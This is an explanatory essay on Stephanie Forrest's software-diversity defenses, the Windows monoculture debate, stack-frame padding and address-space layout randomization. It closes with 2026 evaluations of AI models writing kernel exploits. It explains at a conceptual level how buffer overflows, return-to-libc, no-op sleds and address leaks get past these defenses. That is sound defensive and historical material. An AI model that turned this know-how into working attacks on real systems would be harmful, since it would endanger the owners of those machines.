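# Stephanie Forrest on software diversity and randomization as computer defenses

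## Why identical computers share the same weaknesses

In computer security, software diversity means differences between copies of a program that leave its intended behavior unchanged. An attack that works on one copy may fail on another. The opposite is a software monoculture, in which many computers run the same software, so one flaw affects them all. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, argued that the computer industry had overlooked the value of diversity, and that random variation, introduced automatically and with little overhead, could supply some of it.

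Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist formerly at the University of New Mexico, directs a research center for biocomputation, security and society at Arizona State University. She uses computing to study biology and applies ideas from biology to computing. ASU News' *From wannabe high school math teacher to Regents Professor* (2026) describes her computer models of immunity, influenza and cancer, and her programs that look for intruders in a network roughly as white blood cells look for pathogens.

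### How a flaw becomes control of a computer

Programmers write software as source code in a human-readable language such as C. A compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions a processor carries out. Many different translations would do the same job, but a vendor normally ships the same one to everybody. When someone starts the program, the operating system places it in memory, where every byte has a numbered address. On 1997 computers, identical copies mostly occupied the same addresses.

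A program consists of functions, short routines that call one another. Each running function has its own block of memory, called a stack frame, which holds the function's variables and its return address, the location at which the program continues when the function ends. Suppose a function sets aside 100 bytes, called a buffer, for a name that the user types in. C does not check the length of the input automatically. If the programmer forgot to check it as well, and the user sends 200 bytes, the result is a buffer overflow, in which the extra bytes overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer, and that can include the return address.

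Random input usually makes the program crash, because the program tries to continue at a meaningless address. But an attacker can choose input that makes the new return address point to machine code the attacker has also supplied. When the function ends, the processor jumps to that code and runs it with all the program's privileges. Placing machine code in a running program this way is called code injection. An exploit is any input or code that turns a software flaw into control of a computer.

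Such an exploit depends on two numbers: the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address, and the exact address of the code to run. Forrest and colleagues call these scripts "brittle" because an error in either number makes the attack fail. But the attacker can work out both numbers on a private copy of the program, with no time pressure and nobody watching. If every other copy is identical, the same numbers will work on all of them.

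### The argument of 1997

The paper begins with the advantages of uniformity. Cloning one design is cheap, identical machines behave consistently, and application software moves easily between them. Debugging, distribution and maintenance are also simpler. But cloning a design also copies its errors. Once somebody has a method for breaking into one computer, every computer with the same configuration is vulnerable to it, and the danger grows with the number of such machines on the network.

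The last step in the argument is that attacks would cost much more if each intrusion, virus or worm had to be tailored to one machine. Only sites with valuable information would then be worth attacking, and those sites could pay for stronger protection. Much of the case depends on this step, but it is the most thinly argued. The paper gives no figures for what attacks cost, and an attacker who can automate the tailoring would avoid part of the added cost.

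Forrest and colleagues traced the underlying observation to a 1989 analysis of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that had spread across the Internet in November 1988 and could infect only a few types of machine. They knew of no security system that used the principle.

Three examples from biology support the argument. A stable ecosystem has many species in steady proportions, and it becomes susceptible to fire, infestation and disease if a few species come to dominate. Low genetic diversity within a species leads to health problems, as in endangered animals and breeding programs. The vertebrate immune system gives each individual a unique set of defenses, which helps slow the spread of disease through a population. The immune system is the closest match to what the paper proposes, because individuals are alike in most respects but differ in the defenses a pathogen encounters. Ecosystems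 are a weaker match because their species do different jobs, while two copies of a printing program have to do the same job.

Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* (2002) that the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on July 19, 2001. It entered them all through the same buffer overflow in Microsoft's IIS web server. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw more than three weeks earlier.

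On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines by sending them a configuration file that made its monitoring software look for a 21st value in a list of 20. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, and lists among the remedies a rule that such files be released in stages.

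### What splitting a population changes

The 1997 paper contains no model of how much diversity helps, but a simple invented example gives some idea. In it, *N* machines are split evenly among *k* configurations, and each configuration has an exploitable flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each configuration covers *N/k* machines, so the expected number of exposed machines is *k* × *p* × *N/k* = *pN*, whatever *k* is. The variance, which measures how widely the outcome varies around that average, is *p*(1 − *p*)*N*²/*k*, smaller by a factor of *k* than with a single configuration. The chance that at least one configuration has a flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises as *k* increases.

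For 10,000 machines and *p* = 0.1:

| Configurations | Expected number exposed | Standard deviation | Chance that all are exposed | Chance that some are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,000 | about 2,120 | 1% | 19% |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 950 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Diversity of this kind therefore replaces a rare disaster with frequent small losses, without reducing the average loss. Someone responsible for a country's payment system should probably accept that trade, but a company where one compromised machine gives access to all the others should not, at least until it separates its machines from one another.

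Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because configurations that look different often share code. Suppose that all ten contain the same library, which has a flaw with probability 5%, and that the rest of each configuration's 10% risk lies in its own code. Then all ten are exposed together at least 5% of the time, and adding more configurations that contain the library can't lower that minimum. The chance that some machines are exposed drops to about 45%, since the flaws now tend to occur together. In general, if the flaws of any two configurations have correlation *ρ*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*N*² × [1/*k* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*k*)]. As *k* grows, the variance levels off at *ρ* times its value for a single configuration. The CrowdStrike machines had different owners, hardware and applications, but they all crashed because of one component they shared.

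### The monoculture dispute

In 2003 the argument became a public dispute about Microsoft. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned of "cascade failure", in which each captured machine attacks others like it. Spare machines, they wrote, protect against random faults but not against a flaw that all the machines share. They cited a market estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They wanted governments to limit each operating system to half of the installed base in any critical industry or in government.

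The publisher was a trade association that had backed the antitrust case against Microsoft. Daniel Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, had Microsoft as a major client and fired Geer after the report appeared; Microsoft denied pressing for the firing, according to CRN's *Security Guru* (2004). Geer wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005) that Forrest was probably the first to use "monoculture" in this sense, though the 1997 paper refers only to homogeneous systems.

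Geer and colleagues wanted people to run different products, while Forrest wanted copies of the same product to differ from one another. This difference matters for nearly everything the critics said.

Some critics blamed careless programming. Mike Gunderloy, in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, observed that the Apache web server ran more sites than IIS, and that BIND and sendmail were more widespread than anything of Microsoft's, yet none of the three had suffered comparable worms. On this view, Microsoft's products drew attacks because they were shoddy and because many people disliked the company. However, Moore and colleagues list a March 2001 worm that attacked BIND, and the Morris worm had spread partly through sendmail, although neither cost nearly as much to recover from as Code Red. Coffee (2006), in *Theres More than One Monoculture*, argued more broadly that the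 real monoculture was carelessness, since buffer overflows had been known for two decades when the Morris worm used one, and developers were still producing them nearly two decades later.

Geer and colleagues had already partly conceded this point, since they attributed the danger to market dominance combined with a growing number of unrepaired flaws. It also doesn't weaken the 1997 argument, which is based on the assumption that some flaws remain undiscovered. In the calculation above, better programming lowers *p*, while diversity changes what happens at whatever *p* remains.

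The security consultant Marcus Ranum doubted that Windows machines were all that alike. In a debate at the USENIX technical conference in June 2004, Geer replied that Ranum put too much faith in the diversity of Windows software, according to notes by an attendee, the blogger cdevers (2004). Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later came to agree with Ranum on this point. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier wrote that the Storm worm reached between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs, patches and settings. This fairly corrects the idea that a whole population would be infected at once. But ten million machines is still a great many, and the protection is accidental, since nobody placed these differences where exploits break easily.

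Ranum also objected, according to CRN, that planting three strains of corn protects a farmer against some diseases, but without a fence the deer will eat all three. Forrest and colleagues would likely have agreed, since they had written that cryptography would probably do more good than diversity against forged network addresses and hijacked connections.

Cost was the strongest practical objection to diversity. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that airlines standardize their aircraft because mixed fleets are expensive to buy, run and maintain, even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. Gunderloy asked whether any staff could really secure eight web servers and five databases better than one of each. In the exchange with Aucsmith, Geer argued that uniformity has its own costs. A field with a single crop needs ever more fertilizer,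 pesticide and surveillance, and in computing the corresponding expense is the labor of system administrators. Neither Aucsmith nor Geer gave figures for these costs.

Stamp (2004), in *Risks of Monoculture*, explains why both could be right. Each buyer is drawn to the popular product because it was first to market and support is readily available, but the Internet as a whole would be safer if buyers did not all choose the same one. Stamp calls this a "tragedy of the (security) commons", after the shared pasture that every herder has reason to overgraze. Aucsmith's airline is then sensible to standardize, even though many such decisions together produce a monoculture. Stamp adds that attackers, unlike pathogens, choose their targets, and that a monoculture attracts them because attacks on it have more spectacular results.

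Uniformity can harm a network's own machines as well as outsiders. CodeRedII, a separate worm that used the same IIS flaw in August 2001, aimed seven-eighths of its probes at addresses numerically close to the infected machine's own. Moore and colleagues explain this bias by the assumption that machines on the same network are more likely to run the same software.

Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued against diversity as a remedy. In a story carried by CRN, he said that adding Linux would only produce a "duoculture", and that true diversity would take thousands of operating systems, which nobody could make work together. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) describes Charney bringing up the previous year's SQL Slammer worm at the 2004 debate. The worm had infected a tiny fraction of one percent of the machines on the Internet, but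 its traffic still slowed the network measurably. Geer, who spoke first, had argued that far fewer machines would be open to any one attack if a handful of systems each held a sizable share of the market.

The arithmetic supports Geer on the narrow question, provided that the systems share little code. In the table, a second configuration cuts the chance of total exposure from 10% to 1%. But Slammer shows that a flaw can also harm machines that do not have it. Code Red did this on a smaller scale when its probes crashed or restarted routers and printers that it could not infect.

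Charney also complained that monoculture theory suggested no reasonable solutions. By then the National Science Foundation had awarded Forrest and Mike Reiter of Carnegie Mellon University $750,000 to study how to diversify software automatically, without anyone having to write thousands of separate systems. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would include a form of random variation, and that Geer spoke of "total vindication".

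In his 2010 reassessment, Schneier went further than any of the critics by arguing that a diverse network can be less secure than a uniform one, because it is open to attacks on any of its components and is about as strong as the weakest. The last column of the table shows this case. Geer applied the same formula to employees instead of configurations in 2005. If one infection is enough to spread through a firm of 5,000 people, a risk of 1 in 7,200 per person gives an even chance that the whole firm is infected. Schneier also conceded that machines differ and that running mixed systems takes money and expertise. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought effort was better spent protecting existing systems, and noted that computers that communicate must share some standards.

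Whether uniformity helps or hurts therefore depends on the attack. This mattered to the US Air Force, which was about to put nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers. In October 2007, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University gathered specialists to consider the plan, with Forrest among the speakers. Birman and Schneider's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), separates three cases. Uniformity helps against attacks on badly chosen settings, because experts can carefully prepare one configuration and lock it down. Diversity helps against attacks on programming errors, for the reasons Forrest gave. Uniformity also helps where machines trust one another, because each different kind of machine is another possible entry point from which an intruder can reach the rest.

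The specialists believed that attackers most often got in through bad settings, but had no data to confirm it. They therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with the standard desktop and to add automatic random differences between the copies as the tools became available. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, call that combination "a very sensible defense". It keeps the single product that Aucsmith and Gunderloy wanted and uses software to vary the copies, as Forrest had proposed.

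## What the 1997 paper proposed and tested

### Earlier work on diversity

The Morris worm of 1988 showed how differences between computers can limit an attack. More than 60,000 computers were on the Internet at the time. According to Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, the worm could infect only Sun 3 machines and VAX computers running variants of Berkeley Unix.

Eichin and Rochlis (1989) explain why in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. The worm entered some machines through the mail program sendmail, then fetched the rest of itself in two machine-code versions, one for the VAX and one for the Sun, and tried both. Other computers could run neither. The worm also exploited a buffer overflow in the finger service, which provides information about a machine's users. The overflow worked only on the VAX and failed when the worm tried it on a Sun. Under the heading "Diversity is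 good", Eichin and Rochlis noted that most machines on the network were never in danger, and they drew an analogy with genetic diversity. Forrest and colleagues cite this analysis for the idea, so the comparison with biology predates their paper.

Engineers had also been creating diversity on purpose since the 1970s, mainly to cope with bugs. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes one such method, N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a vote among their outputs decides the result. A later paper from Forrest's group, *Randomized Instruction Set Emulation to Disrupt Binary Code Injection Attacks* (Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues, 2003), explains that people can write by hand the ten or so versions that N-version programming typically involves,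 but that making an attacker rework an exploit for every computer could take as many versions as there are copies of the program, which only an automatic method can produce.

The security researcher Fred Cohen had already proposed such methods in *Operating system protection through program evolution* (1993), which described automatically rewriting programs into equivalent ones. According to university lecture slides of the same title, Cohen defined two programs as equivalent if identical inputs produce identical outputs. His techniques included reordering instructions, inserting useless ones, and encoding a program in new symbols that the computer translates back as the program runs. In Cohen's view, attacks often succeed because they keep changing while defenses stay the same.

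Baudry (2018), in *Software Diversity*, lists Cohen and Forrest as the pioneers of automatic diversification. Forrest and colleagues did not cite Cohen in 1997, although the group did in 2003. Barrantes and colleagues credit the 1997 paper with introducing deliberate variation in the layout of data as well as code, yet they also list Cohen's paper among earlier experiments with data layouts. In a mailing-list post, *Preventing exploitation with rebasing*, Cohen (2003) dated his earlier work to 1992 and recommended it as "a more general approach" than moving programs to different addresses. The 1997 paper has a better claim to originality for its general rule for finding things to randomize.

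### "Arbitrary" should mean random

Forrest and colleagues wanted to vary the properties that a programming language leaves unspecified. For example, C does not specify how far apart two variables in a function must be in memory, so a correct program cannot depend on the distance. But a given compiler normally chooses the same distance every time, and an exploit can depend on it. The researchers wrote that when a language definition describes something as "arbitrary", that should mean "random" and not "unspecified but usually constant".

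Forrest and her coauthors called the idealized computer that a language definition describes "the box". A program inside the box relies only on what the language guarantees. To "surround the box with noise" is to vary everything else as much as possible from one copy to the next. Their other slogan, "avoid unnecessary consistency", expresses the same idea. Legitimate programs should run as before, while exploits that rely on accidental regularities should fail, including exploits for flaws nobody has discovered yet.

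Some legitimate programs also rely on accidents. A program may read past the end of a variable and work only because the neighboring memory happens to hold a harmless value. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that randomization could expose such bugs and disrupt ordinary use. It would also complicate testing, though they argued that an implementation that survives random variation deserves more trust than one that doesn't. This is reasonable if the developer tests many variants before release, but less reassuring for a user whose copy is the only one that crashes.

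Four guidelines narrowed the search for useful variations:

1. Users should see predictable behavior, and the same input should produce the same output on different computers.
2. Variation should go where it will most disrupt known or anticipated attacks.
3. Costs should be low, both in running time and in the work of introducing and maintaining the differences.
4. The differences should come from random choice. Methods that use knowledge of what the varied property means are possible, but Forrest and colleagues thought they would scale less well.

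The third guideline favors changes made late in the process. If the operating system varies a program while loading it, the vendor can ship the same file to everybody. Varying the program during compilation means producing and distributing a different file for each machine. Having programmers write several versions takes the most work, because it repeats development. Forrest and colleagues therefore expected late changes to be the most successful, but they surveyed early ones too.

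### What could vary

The simplest candidate was to have the compiler insert "no-op" instructions, which do nothing, at random places in a program. These slightly shift the position of the instructions after them and may change how long the program takes to run. That change in running time might disrupt timing attacks, in which someone works out a secret encryption key from how long a calculation takes, although Forrest and colleagues noted that other remedies existed. Compilers already use no-ops to align code with the processor's fast cache memory, and random insertion could spoil that alignment.

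Changing the order of code can slow a program more. A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor always executes from beginning to end. Shuffling the blocks in memory changes where instructions are, and jumps between blocks preserve the order of execution. But compilers place blocks carefully for speed, so Forrest and colleagues expected shuffling to cause a large slowdown. They also thought it would do little against most viruses that infect program files. Such a virus typically adds its code at the end of the file and inserts a single jump to it, which works however the blocks are arranged.

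A compiler can also reorder the instructions within a block, as long as no instruction runs before the ones it depends on. An unpublished 1996 study of the source code of Linux, a free operating system, had found a very large number of possible orderings. Here too, a careless choice of ordering could make a program much slower. Techniques developed for parallel computers could produce other orderings, but Forrest and colleagues did not know which attacks, if any, these would stop.

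Memory layout looked more promising because buffer overflows were an important route of attack. The compiler could add random padding to stack frames or shuffle the positions of variables. A more radical design would put each new stack frame at an unpredictable location instead of directly after the previous one, but managing memory would then take more work. All these changes risk breaking the conventions that let separately compiled software work together, including shared libraries (collections of routines that many programs use).

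Some variations concern a program's surroundings. Before a program's code runs, the operating system stores its command-line arguments (the words the user typed to start it) and various settings. The system could place these at random addresses. The catalogue lists no attack beside this variation, but the experiment that followed included one.

Programs also use names or numbers to specify system calls to the operating system and calls to shared libraries. If each machine used different names and a different order of arguments, a virus or worm from elsewhere would have much more trouble running. Newly bought programs would too, so the scheme needs an import procedure to convert foreign software to the local format. Many files also start with a signature that identifies their type. A machine could replace these signatures with random alternatives and convert incoming files to match.

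Renaming common system files would be "highly effective" against intruding code that looks for them, but it would make administration unreasonably difficult unless authorized administrators had a secure tool to translate the random names back.

Random run-time checks are different because they detect the flaw itself. Many intrusions would fail if every program checked the bounds of every buffer, but developers rarely included these checks in finished software because they thought them too slow. Forrest and colleagues suggested that each program perform only a few, chosen at random. Suppose each copy of a program performs 5% of its possible checks, independently of the other copies. A particular overflow then goes unchecked on 95% of machines, so any one machine is poorly protected. But the chance that a worm attacks 100 machines without triggering the relevant check is 0.95^100, about 0.6%.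 The method would therefore be better at warning a population early than at protecting an individual computer.

### The experiment with padded stack frames

Forrest and colleagues built and tested one item from this catalogue, padding stack frames. They modified version 2.7.2.1 of gcc, a widely used free compiler. Whenever a function allocated more than 16 bytes of stack space for a variable, the modified compiler added a random multiple of 8 bytes, from 8 to 64. They set the threshold to save space, reasoning that an attacker needs a fairly large buffer to hold the attack code. They had not tried other thresholds.

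The test used a published attack on lpr, the Linux command that sends files to a printer. The command ran with root (administrator) privileges, so an ordinary user who took control of it gained control of the computer. One of its functions copied a command-line argument into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length. An overlong argument overwrote the return address, and the processor jumped to attack code in the original copy of the argument, which was still in memory. After Forrest and colleagues recompiled lpr with the modified gcc, the larger buffer kept the overflow from reaching the return address, and the attack failed.

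The padding required little extra memory or processor time. In the compression program gzip, only 17 of 125 stack slots were large enough for padding, though they accounted for 93% of the program's stack use. The padding averaged 36 bytes per slot, or roughly 600 bytes in total. In gcc itself, 313 of 6,183 slots qualified, accounting for 64.7% of stack use. Forrest and colleagues estimated that the method needs 10–15% more static stack space, which the compiler sets aside in advance. They found a negligible difference in processor time for both programs but expected that tests on more programs might reveal some slowdown.

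The experiment is convincing evidence that the compiler change works, but much weaker evidence about diversity. It covers only one attack on one program. The published exploit was also written for the standard lpr, and every padded buffer is at least 8 bytes larger than the standard one. An exploit that relies on the exact standard distance therefore fails on all padded copies, and would do so even if they all had the same padding. A test of diversity would take an exploit tuned to one padded copy and try it on others, but Forrest and colleagues reported no such test.

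One padded buffer has 8 equally likely sizes, or 3 bits of entropy, so about 1,250 of 10,000 independently compiled copies would share any given size. An exploit tuned to that size would have the right distance to the return address on all of them, and an attacker who could keep trying would need at most eight attempts per machine. With a second padded slot between the buffer and the return address, the total padding has 15 possible values, but they are not equally likely. The middle value, 72 bytes, arises from 8 of the 64 combinations, so the attacker's best single guess still succeeds one time in eight.

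Attackers also had ways to avoid guessing. Barrantes and colleagues describe exploits that contain many copies of the new return address, so that one is likely to land in the right place. Other exploits put a long run of no-ops before the attack code, so that a jump to anywhere in the run leads to the code. Attackers had developed these methods to cope with ordinary differences between versions of a program. Random padding forces them to use such methods and to make the attack larger in proportion to the range of the padding, but a range of only 56 bytes adds little to their work. A separate defense, StackGuard, places a hard-to-guess value just before the return address and checks it before the function ends. This catches most attacks that reach the return address by overwriting the memory leading up to it.

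Padding mainly changes one of the two numbers an exploit needs, the distance to the return address, and has little effect on the other, the location of the attack code. In the lpr attack, the code was in the original command-line argument, which Forrest and colleagues pointed out Linux stored at a highly predictable address. They planned to randomize that address too, a step toward the address randomization that operating systems later adopted.

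### Is this security through obscurity?

Security specialists distrust "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. The standard example is a secret encryption algorithm, which often turns out to have serious flaws once somebody reveals it. Randomized software seems open to the same complaint, since the flaw is still there and the attacker only lacks some details. Cohen had even listed obscurity as a purpose of program evolution, because a rewritten program is harder to analyze.

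Forrest and colleagues agreed that the distrust was warranted, but replied that all security depends on keeping something secret, such as a password or a private key. Randomization automatically adds new secrets. An exploit needs this secret information to work, but a properly functioning program does not. They added that randomization removes some obscurity from the software, because it eliminates hidden regularities that the designer never intended and that an attacker might discover first.

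The reply answers the objection in principle. Reading the source code of the modified gcc does not reveal how much padding a particular copy of lpr received, and an owner whose padding becomes known can recompile the program. But the padding is easy to guess, since it has only 3 bits of entropy, compared with about 13 for a four-digit PIN. Anyone who can read the program file can also work out the amount, because the compiler fixes it there. Choosing a new layout each time the program loads would avoid this second weakness, which is another reason to prefer late variation.

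### What diversity could not stop

Forrest and colleagues tried to match their methods to common kinds of attack, but few if any reliable statistics existed on which attacks succeeded most often. They thought changes to compilation were unlikely to prevent race conditions, in which two normally functioning programs interfere with each other through a shared resource, often a file. Varying that resource would probably work better. They also thought no single diversity technique was likely to deal with all denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unusable, because some exploit software errors and others exploit missing limits or poor policies. They preferred cryptography for insecure channels.

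The broadest exception is any flaw "within the box", where a program does exactly what its source code specifies and that behavior is dangerous. The Morris worm used one such flaw in sendmail, a debugging feature that let the sender of a message run a program on the receiving computer. Many systems shipped with the feature switched on. Eichin and Rochlis report that the worm also guessed passwords, starting with obvious ones such as the user's name. Random padding would have made the finger overflow harder to exploit, but the worm could still have entered through sendmail or with a guessed password.

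## Randomizing memory addresses and machine instructions

The 1997 stack padding left the attack code's address predictable. Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) makes addresses unpredictable by loading the parts of a program at different places each time it starts. Forrest and colleagues had listed some similar changes, such as random addresses for stack frames and start-up data, but none moved a whole program or library as a block, which is what ASLR mostly does.

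Random addresses had served as secrets before. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues describe a 1993 system by Yarvin, Bukowski and Anderson in which one program could use another's buffer only if it knew the buffer's random address. Yarvin and colleagues calculated that 32-bit addresses were too easy to guess, but that 64-bit addresses would be safe if each wrong guess delayed the guesser.

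The PaX team, which wrote security patches for Linux, produced the first implementation of ASLR in 2001, according to Marco Gisbert (2016) in *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLR's Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems*. PaX's documentation calls ASLR "a form of diversification". In *Address Obfuscation* (August 2003), Bhatkar, DuVarney and Sekar presented a related method that also padded stack frames. They described it as one instance of a broader idea, diversity in the nonfunctional aspects of software, which they credited to Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley. OpenBSD, a free operating system, had address randomization by 2004. The standard Linux kernel gained a weaker form than PaX's in 2005, and Windows added it in Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007.

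### How many guesses an attacker needs

PaX divides a program's memory into three areas. One holds the program's own code and global data, another holds shared libraries and memory that the program requests as it runs, and the third is the main stack. When the program starts, PaX picks a random offset for each area and shifts the whole area by that amount. Legitimate code still works because the system gives it the real addresses. An exploit that relies on a fixed address will usually send the program to the wrong place and crash it, which also reveals the attack.

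On 32-bit Intel computers, the offset for the libraries has only 16 bits of entropy, which allows 65,536 possible positions. The lowest 12 bits of an address give a position within a page, the 4,096-byte unit in which the system manages memory, so shifting whole pages cannot change them. PaX also leaves the top 4 bits unchanged to keep room for large blocks of memory.

With *n* random bits, there are 2^*n* equally likely layouts. Suppose each wrong guess crashes the program. If it restarts with the same layout, the attacker can rule out each failed guess. The right guess is equally likely to come at any point in the attacker's list, so finding it takes (2^*n* + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 2^(*n*−1). If the program restarts with a new layout each time, earlier failures don't help the attacker. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/2^*n*, and the average is 2^*n* guesses. For 16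 bits, the averages are about 32,768 and 65,536.

Redrawing the layout therefore only doubles the attacker's work, the same gain as one extra bit of entropy. After 65,536 different guesses at a fixed layout, the attacker is certain to have succeeded, but if the layout is redrawn after each guess, the chance is about 63%.

Randomization works better against a worm that tries each computer only once. If the 359,000 machines that Code Red infected had each had a random 16-bit layout, a worm making one guess per machine would have captured five or six of them on average. But a worm can keep guessing, and every machine it captures can make guesses too.

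### The 216-second attack

Shacham and colleagues tested this arithmetic on the Apache web server. Apache handles connections with child processes, which are copies of a parent process and share its memory layout. When a wrong guess crashes a child, the parent replaces it with another that has the same layout, so an attacker can try the possibilities one by one.

The server also ran under a PaX rule that a page of memory may be writable or executable, but not both. This blocks code injection, because the attacker's code arrives in writable memory. The researchers instead redirected Apache to a function already in the standard C library, a technique called return-to-libc. Such an attack normally also requires guessing a stack address, which adds 24 bits. In Apache, however, a pointer to the attacker's data happened to be conveniently placed on the stack, so the researchers had to guess only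 the 16-bit library offset.

In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. It needed about 6.4 megabytes of network traffic on average. The current version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so the researchers had added one modeled on a flaw in an Oracle extension. They concluded that on 32-bit machines, the only benefit of randomization like PaX's was a small slowdown in the spread of worms.

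In *Re*, a mailing-list reply, Eren (2004) quotes objections from Brad Spengler, who developed the grsecurity patches for Linux. Spengler accused the researchers of attacking a straw man because they had used one kind of flaw and relied on the convenient contents of Apache's stack. He said the two computers also seemed to be on a local network, where connecting is about a hundred times faster than over the Internet. He added that Apache's setting of 150 simultaneous connections, which determined the speed of the attack, was unusual for server software.

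These objections cast fair doubt on the figure of 216 seconds, but less on the conclusion. Even if the attack ran a hundred times more slowly, it would take six hours on average, which is still practical if nobody notices. Whether anybody would respond to tens of thousands of crashes matters more. Spengler thought that monitoring software could recognize an attack from fewer than five crashes, and that administrators could find the secret flaw the attacker was exploiting by studying the record of a crash.

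Shacham and colleagues had considered such monitoring and doubted that it would help. If the monitor shuts the server down, anyone who can crash the server can keep it offline, and they cited an estimate that Amazon lost about $180,000 per hour of downtime. If the monitor waits for ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute, and the average attack takes two and a half days. Blocking the sender fails if the guesses come from thousands of captured machines. Spengler replied that nobody was known to use such a large network against a single server, and that an hour offline might cost a company less than the theft of 100,000 credit card numbers. For a company that holds valuable data, Spengler's preference for stopping the server seems right. But ASLR on 32-bit machines then depends on a person or program reacting to the crashes.

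Larger addresses mostly solve the guessing problem. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available for randomization. At about 150 guesses per second, the rate in their test, searching half of the 2^40 positions would take more than a century. Programs that run in 32-bit mode on such machines do not benefit from the larger addresses.

For 32-bit machines, Shacham and colleagues favored randomizing during compilation, which can shuffle the functions within a library and add 10 to 12 bits of randomness. This conflicts with the preference for late changes in the 1997 paper, but the system can conveniently move only whole pages when it loads a program. A compiler can make finer changes, but any user of the machine can look them up, as with the stack padding.

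### One leaked address can be enough

Randomizing 40 bits of an address rather than 16 does not help if the attacker can read an address instead of guessing it. ASLR shifts all the contents of a memory area by the same amount, so the distances within it stay the same. If one function in a library is always 5,000 bytes after another, an attacker who learns the address of either can calculate the address of the other, and of everything else in that library.

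Address leaks usually come from a second flaw that makes a program reveal part of its memory. Shacham and colleagues cite a 2002 demonstration of this against PaX. Re-randomizing addresses frequently does little against guessing, but it helps here because a leaked address soon goes out of date. The finer variations that Forrest and colleagues had listed, such as shuffling variables, would also help because they change distances within a program's memory that ASLR leaves the same in every copy.

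Leaks matter especially for the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. Edge (2013), in *Kernel address space layout randomization*, reports that Linux had long randomized the memory addresses of ordinary programs when the developer Kees Cook proposed doing the same for the kernel, building on a 2011 proposal by Dan Rosenberg. Linux added KASLR in 2014. It randomly chooses the kernel's location each time the computer starts, so a leaked address stays useful to an attacker until the next restart.

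### Exploits written by AI in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published tests of its language model Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the kernel of FreeBSD, another free operating system. With no human help after the initial request, it wrote an exploit that gave an attacker full control of the machine over the Internet. FreeBSD did not randomize its kernel's address, so the exploit could reuse kernel code at known locations without first finding a leak that revealed them. The vulnerable function also lacked another obstacle, the usual guard value in front of its return address.

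FreeBSD has randomized the memory layout of ordinary 64-bit programs by default since version 13.2, according to its *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* page. The kernel still had no such protection in May 2026. A bug report from that month, FreeBSD's *kcmp comparison results leak kernel object address ordering* (2026), is labeled "informational — no KASLR", since information about kernel addresses matters less when the kernel's location isn't secret. In June, FreeBSD (2026) fixed a flaw that had let local users turn off ASLR for privileged programs.

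The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel, including a number that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of these into a successful remote attack, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's several layers of defense, of which KASLR is only one. The model did succeed at attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws, for instance using one to reveal kernel addresses and another to change memory at the right place.

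Carlini and colleagues count KASLR among the "hard barriers", as distinct from defenses that mainly make an attacker's work tedious, which language models may weaken considerably. Their own results suggest that KASLR is a hard barrier for an attacker who can write to memory but can't read any addresses, though it adds only one more step for an attacker who can easily find another flaw.

A footnote in the same article is relevant to the 1997 argument. Carlini and colleagues write that exploits often depend on the particular system, and that recompiling the kernel with different settings would probably break the details of the two Linux exploits they describe. Forrest and colleagues had called such scripts brittle for the same reason. But the model produced the harder of the two exploits in less than a day for under $2,000, so adapting an exploit to another version of the kernel may no longer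 take much skilled labor.

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured how much the defenses help. They gave AI models 898 known flaws and two hours to exploit each one, first with the main defenses off. They then repeated the successful cases with the defenses on. The table shows how many working exploits the two strongest models produced.

| Target | Mythos Preview, defenses off | Mythos Preview, defenses on | GPT-5.5, defenses off | GPT-5.5, defenses on |
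|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defenses stopped most of the exploits. But Wang and colleagues switched on ASLR or KASLR together with other protections, so the table cannot show how much randomization contributed. Some of the exploits that still worked changed only the part of an address that randomization leaves fixed, and others relied on leaks.

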